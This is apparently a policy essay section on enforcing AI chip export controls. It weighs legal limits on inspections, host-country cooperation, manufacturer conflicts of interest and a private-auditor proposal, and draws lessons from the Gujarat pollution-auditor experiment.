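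In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court showed how narrow the exception is. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four because owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker before they had to comply. It said it had recognized only four closely regulated trades: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, although they need licenses and follow many rules.

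Under current law, a chip reseller in California seems closer to a hotel than to a gun shop, which officials can inspect without a warrant. The export rules are detailed, but they regulate exports, and nobody needs a license to open a server warehouse. Congress could strengthen the case for surprise inspections without warrants by creating a register of dealers, requiring standard records and setting limits on the visits. The national security interest would also strengthen the case. Even so, a court might decide that inspectors could do their job with warrants.

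Warrants would not be a great obstacle. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspections, the Supreme Court said that a judge can issue a warrant without evidence against a firm if the agency chose the firm under a neutral plan. A random draw of registered dealers would probably qualify. The judge can also issue the warrant without telling the firm, so the inspection remains a surprise. If BIS needs only records, it can issue a subpoena, which the firm can challenge in court.

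Private auditors can avoid most of this, because the Fourth Amendment applies to the government and a reseller can agree by contract to let them into its warehouse. But as with cloud customers' records, this is less certain if BIS directs each visit.

### The host country's consent

In other countries, American officials go as guests, and the host government decides how welcome they are.

In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits under a 2004 understanding and can send an official. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 62 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022, 238 in fiscal 2023 and 174 in fiscal 2024, compared with roughly two million exports a year. The increase in 2023 came just after BIS announced that it would restrict companies whose governments blocked checks. China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter, so the policy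 may explain only part of the increase.

David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told the February hearing that he had not yet seen evidence of China blocking requests for extended periods. But when the Chinese government schedules a visit and the ministry can choose which building the officer sees, the visit is a poor way to catch a company that the government wants to have the chips.

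A private auditor would probably fare worse in China. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval, and that could cover an auditor's report to BIS. In 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for its clients, and detained five local employees. Few auditors would want to look for smuggled chips there. For now, China also has few licensed H200s, the most advanced type permitted, to inspect. Nvidia says it has stopped selling them there, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*.

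Singapore is far more cooperative. Its authorities took part in the June 2025 check on Megaspeed (MeriTalk, *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*). Singapore can also act alone, and its officers can make searches that American officers could not. In February 2025 police and customs officers there searched 22 places, arrested nine people and charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment.

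The charge was fraud partly because Singapore does not consider itself obliged to enforce another country's export controls. Its police can act when a smuggler lies to a supplier in Singapore, but an openly declared sale that breaks only American rules might give them nothing to investigate. The Bureau says recent US trade agreements with several countries require those countries to align their controls with American ones and coordinate on enforcement. These promises could help inspectors get access, although a government that gains jobs and tax revenue from data centers may not be eager to find smuggled chips in them.

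Foreign governments may also suspect American motives. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) points out that France's AI Commission saw President Biden's 2023 order on AI as reinforcing American dominance. A host government would probably find joint inspections easier to defend at home than visits by American officials alone.

### The manufacturer

Nvidia has advantages that no other inspector has. It can tell a real chip from a fake, it has the repair records, and its software can collect information from chips in countries where BIS has no officer. It can also refuse to sell to customers who will not let its staff in.

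Nvidia loses revenue when it finds that a customer is a smuggler. Megaspeed bought up to $13 billion of Nvidia servers, according to CBS News. An employee who raises doubts about such a large customer needs to be sure that managers will support them. An inspector with no financial stake in the sales would have had good reason to visit Megaspeed as soon as Nvidia's catalog of Megaspeed's sites came up about 50,000 GPUs short.

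Server builders have the same conflict. Super Micro's compliance staff ordered audits while a co-founder was allegedly helping the smugglers. This suggests that a company's own diligent inspectors can still fail if someone senior wants them to.

The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This sensible duty would make it riskier for a chipmaker to keep quiet, but someone outside the company should still decide whether a customer has passed inspection.

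### Accredited export auditors

Under the IAPS proposal, buyers of certain goods would have to hire a private auditor that BIS had accredited. The auditor would make random on-site inspections and look for other signs of diversion. If it found evidence of a possible violation, it would have to report this to BIS, which could investigate and impose penalties.

BIS would approve each auditor's plan in advance and could penalize an auditor that failed to carry it out. Accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, and new specialist firms could apply. Manufacturers could also apply, which seems unwise because they profit from the sales.

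Grunewald suggests that BIS either write the requirement into export licenses or waive the license for buyers who use an approved auditor. Before November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia needed no license, so the waiver would have been of little use there. Now that they do need one, they might prefer an auditor's visits to waiting for BIS to decide on each shipment. As of July 2026, BIS had no system for accrediting such auditors, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

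The proposal would cost an estimated $2.5 million a year for every million chips, or about 0.005 percent of their purchase price. This implies a price of $50,000 a chip:

$2.5 million ÷ 0.00005 = $50 billion for a million chips

The audits would cost $2.50 per chip each year. IAPS calls this an upper bound, although it assumes only about $3,000 a visit. Even if careful inspections cost four times as much, they would come to only $10 a year for a $50,000 chip. The industry can afford that, so the proposal makes sense even if the estimate is wrong.

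The private system would also grow more easily than BIS. If the number of chips doubled, auditors would earn twice as much and could hire more people without waiting for Congress. IAPS estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need three full-time staff for two to five months to set up the program, and six to 14 full-time staff to run it.

The weakness is that the buyer chooses and pays the auditor. Even an honest data center will want a cheap visit that causes little disruption, while a smuggler will want an auditor who finds nothing. Auditors who please their clients will get more work, whether or not anyone offers a bribe. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) advises export auditors to consider the incentives of whoever supplies them with information, and regulators should likewise consider the auditors' own incentives.

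### The experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one group, the factories went on hiring their auditors as before. In the other, the researchers changed several things together for two years:

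- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

The old system had produced mostly false reports. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors had made them up to show compliance.

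Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met a pollution standard. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. So the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. The same team's experiment with extra government inspections in Gujarat had found no significant fall in average pollution, so more truthful reports seem to have reduced pollution more than additional visits did.

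The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered. Randomly assigning auditors would do little if they still depended on the factory for payment, and paying them from a central fund might do little if nobody checked their work.

The results may not carry over fully to AI chips. A factory can respond to an honest audit by cleaning its filters, but a reseller that has sent its servers to Shenzhen cannot easily get them back. A smuggler can also afford a much bigger bribe than most factories in Gujarat could. The Gujarat auditors generally needed only to report their instrument readings, while even an honest chip auditor may mistake a dummy server for a real one.

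### Better rules for chip auditors

The IAPS proposal has few of the features that worked in Gujarat, at least in its published summary.

| In Gujarat | In the IAPS proposal |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No, the importer chooses |
| Payment from a central fund | No, the importer pays |
| Independent rechecks of a random sample | Not specified |
| More pay for accurate reports | No, though BIS can penalize auditors who do not follow their plan |

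BIS's power to approve the plan is useful, but an auditor could make every visit in the plan and still write a false report. The proposal would be much stronger if BIS assigned the auditors and paid them from a fund that chip buyers had to pay into. An annual charge of $10 per chip would raise $10 million for every million chips, or nearly $12,000 for each of the 840 visits. Congress might have to authorize the charge.

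Random assignment would reduce the competition that IAPS hopes will lower costs. BIS could keep some of that competition by giving more work to the auditors who do best in tests with hidden dummy servers, which would reward them for finding smugglers instead of pleasing clients.

Rechecks matter most. Suppose BIS officers recheck a random tenth of all visits and detect every false report among them. An auditor who writes 20 false reports then has an 88 percent chance of being caught (1 − 0.9^20). One who writes a single false report for a large bribe has only a 10 percent chance, so BIS should recheck large sites and new customers more often and ban any auditor caught lying.

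For five million chips, rechecking a tenth of the 4,200 annual visits would mean about 420 rechecks a year, equal to nearly a quarter of the end-use checks BIS made in fiscal 2025. BIS would probably need more staff than IAPS expects, but far fewer than if it made every visit itself.

This suggests dividing the work. Private auditors could make the routine visits, while BIS rechecked their work and inspected the most suspicious firms. Nvidia could confirm which chip had signed each response, but not decide whether the customer passed. The host country could send officers on visits that might require a search or an arrest.

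If Malaysia let the auditors in without warning, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could in return give it the list of chip buyers it wants, along with the auditors' findings.
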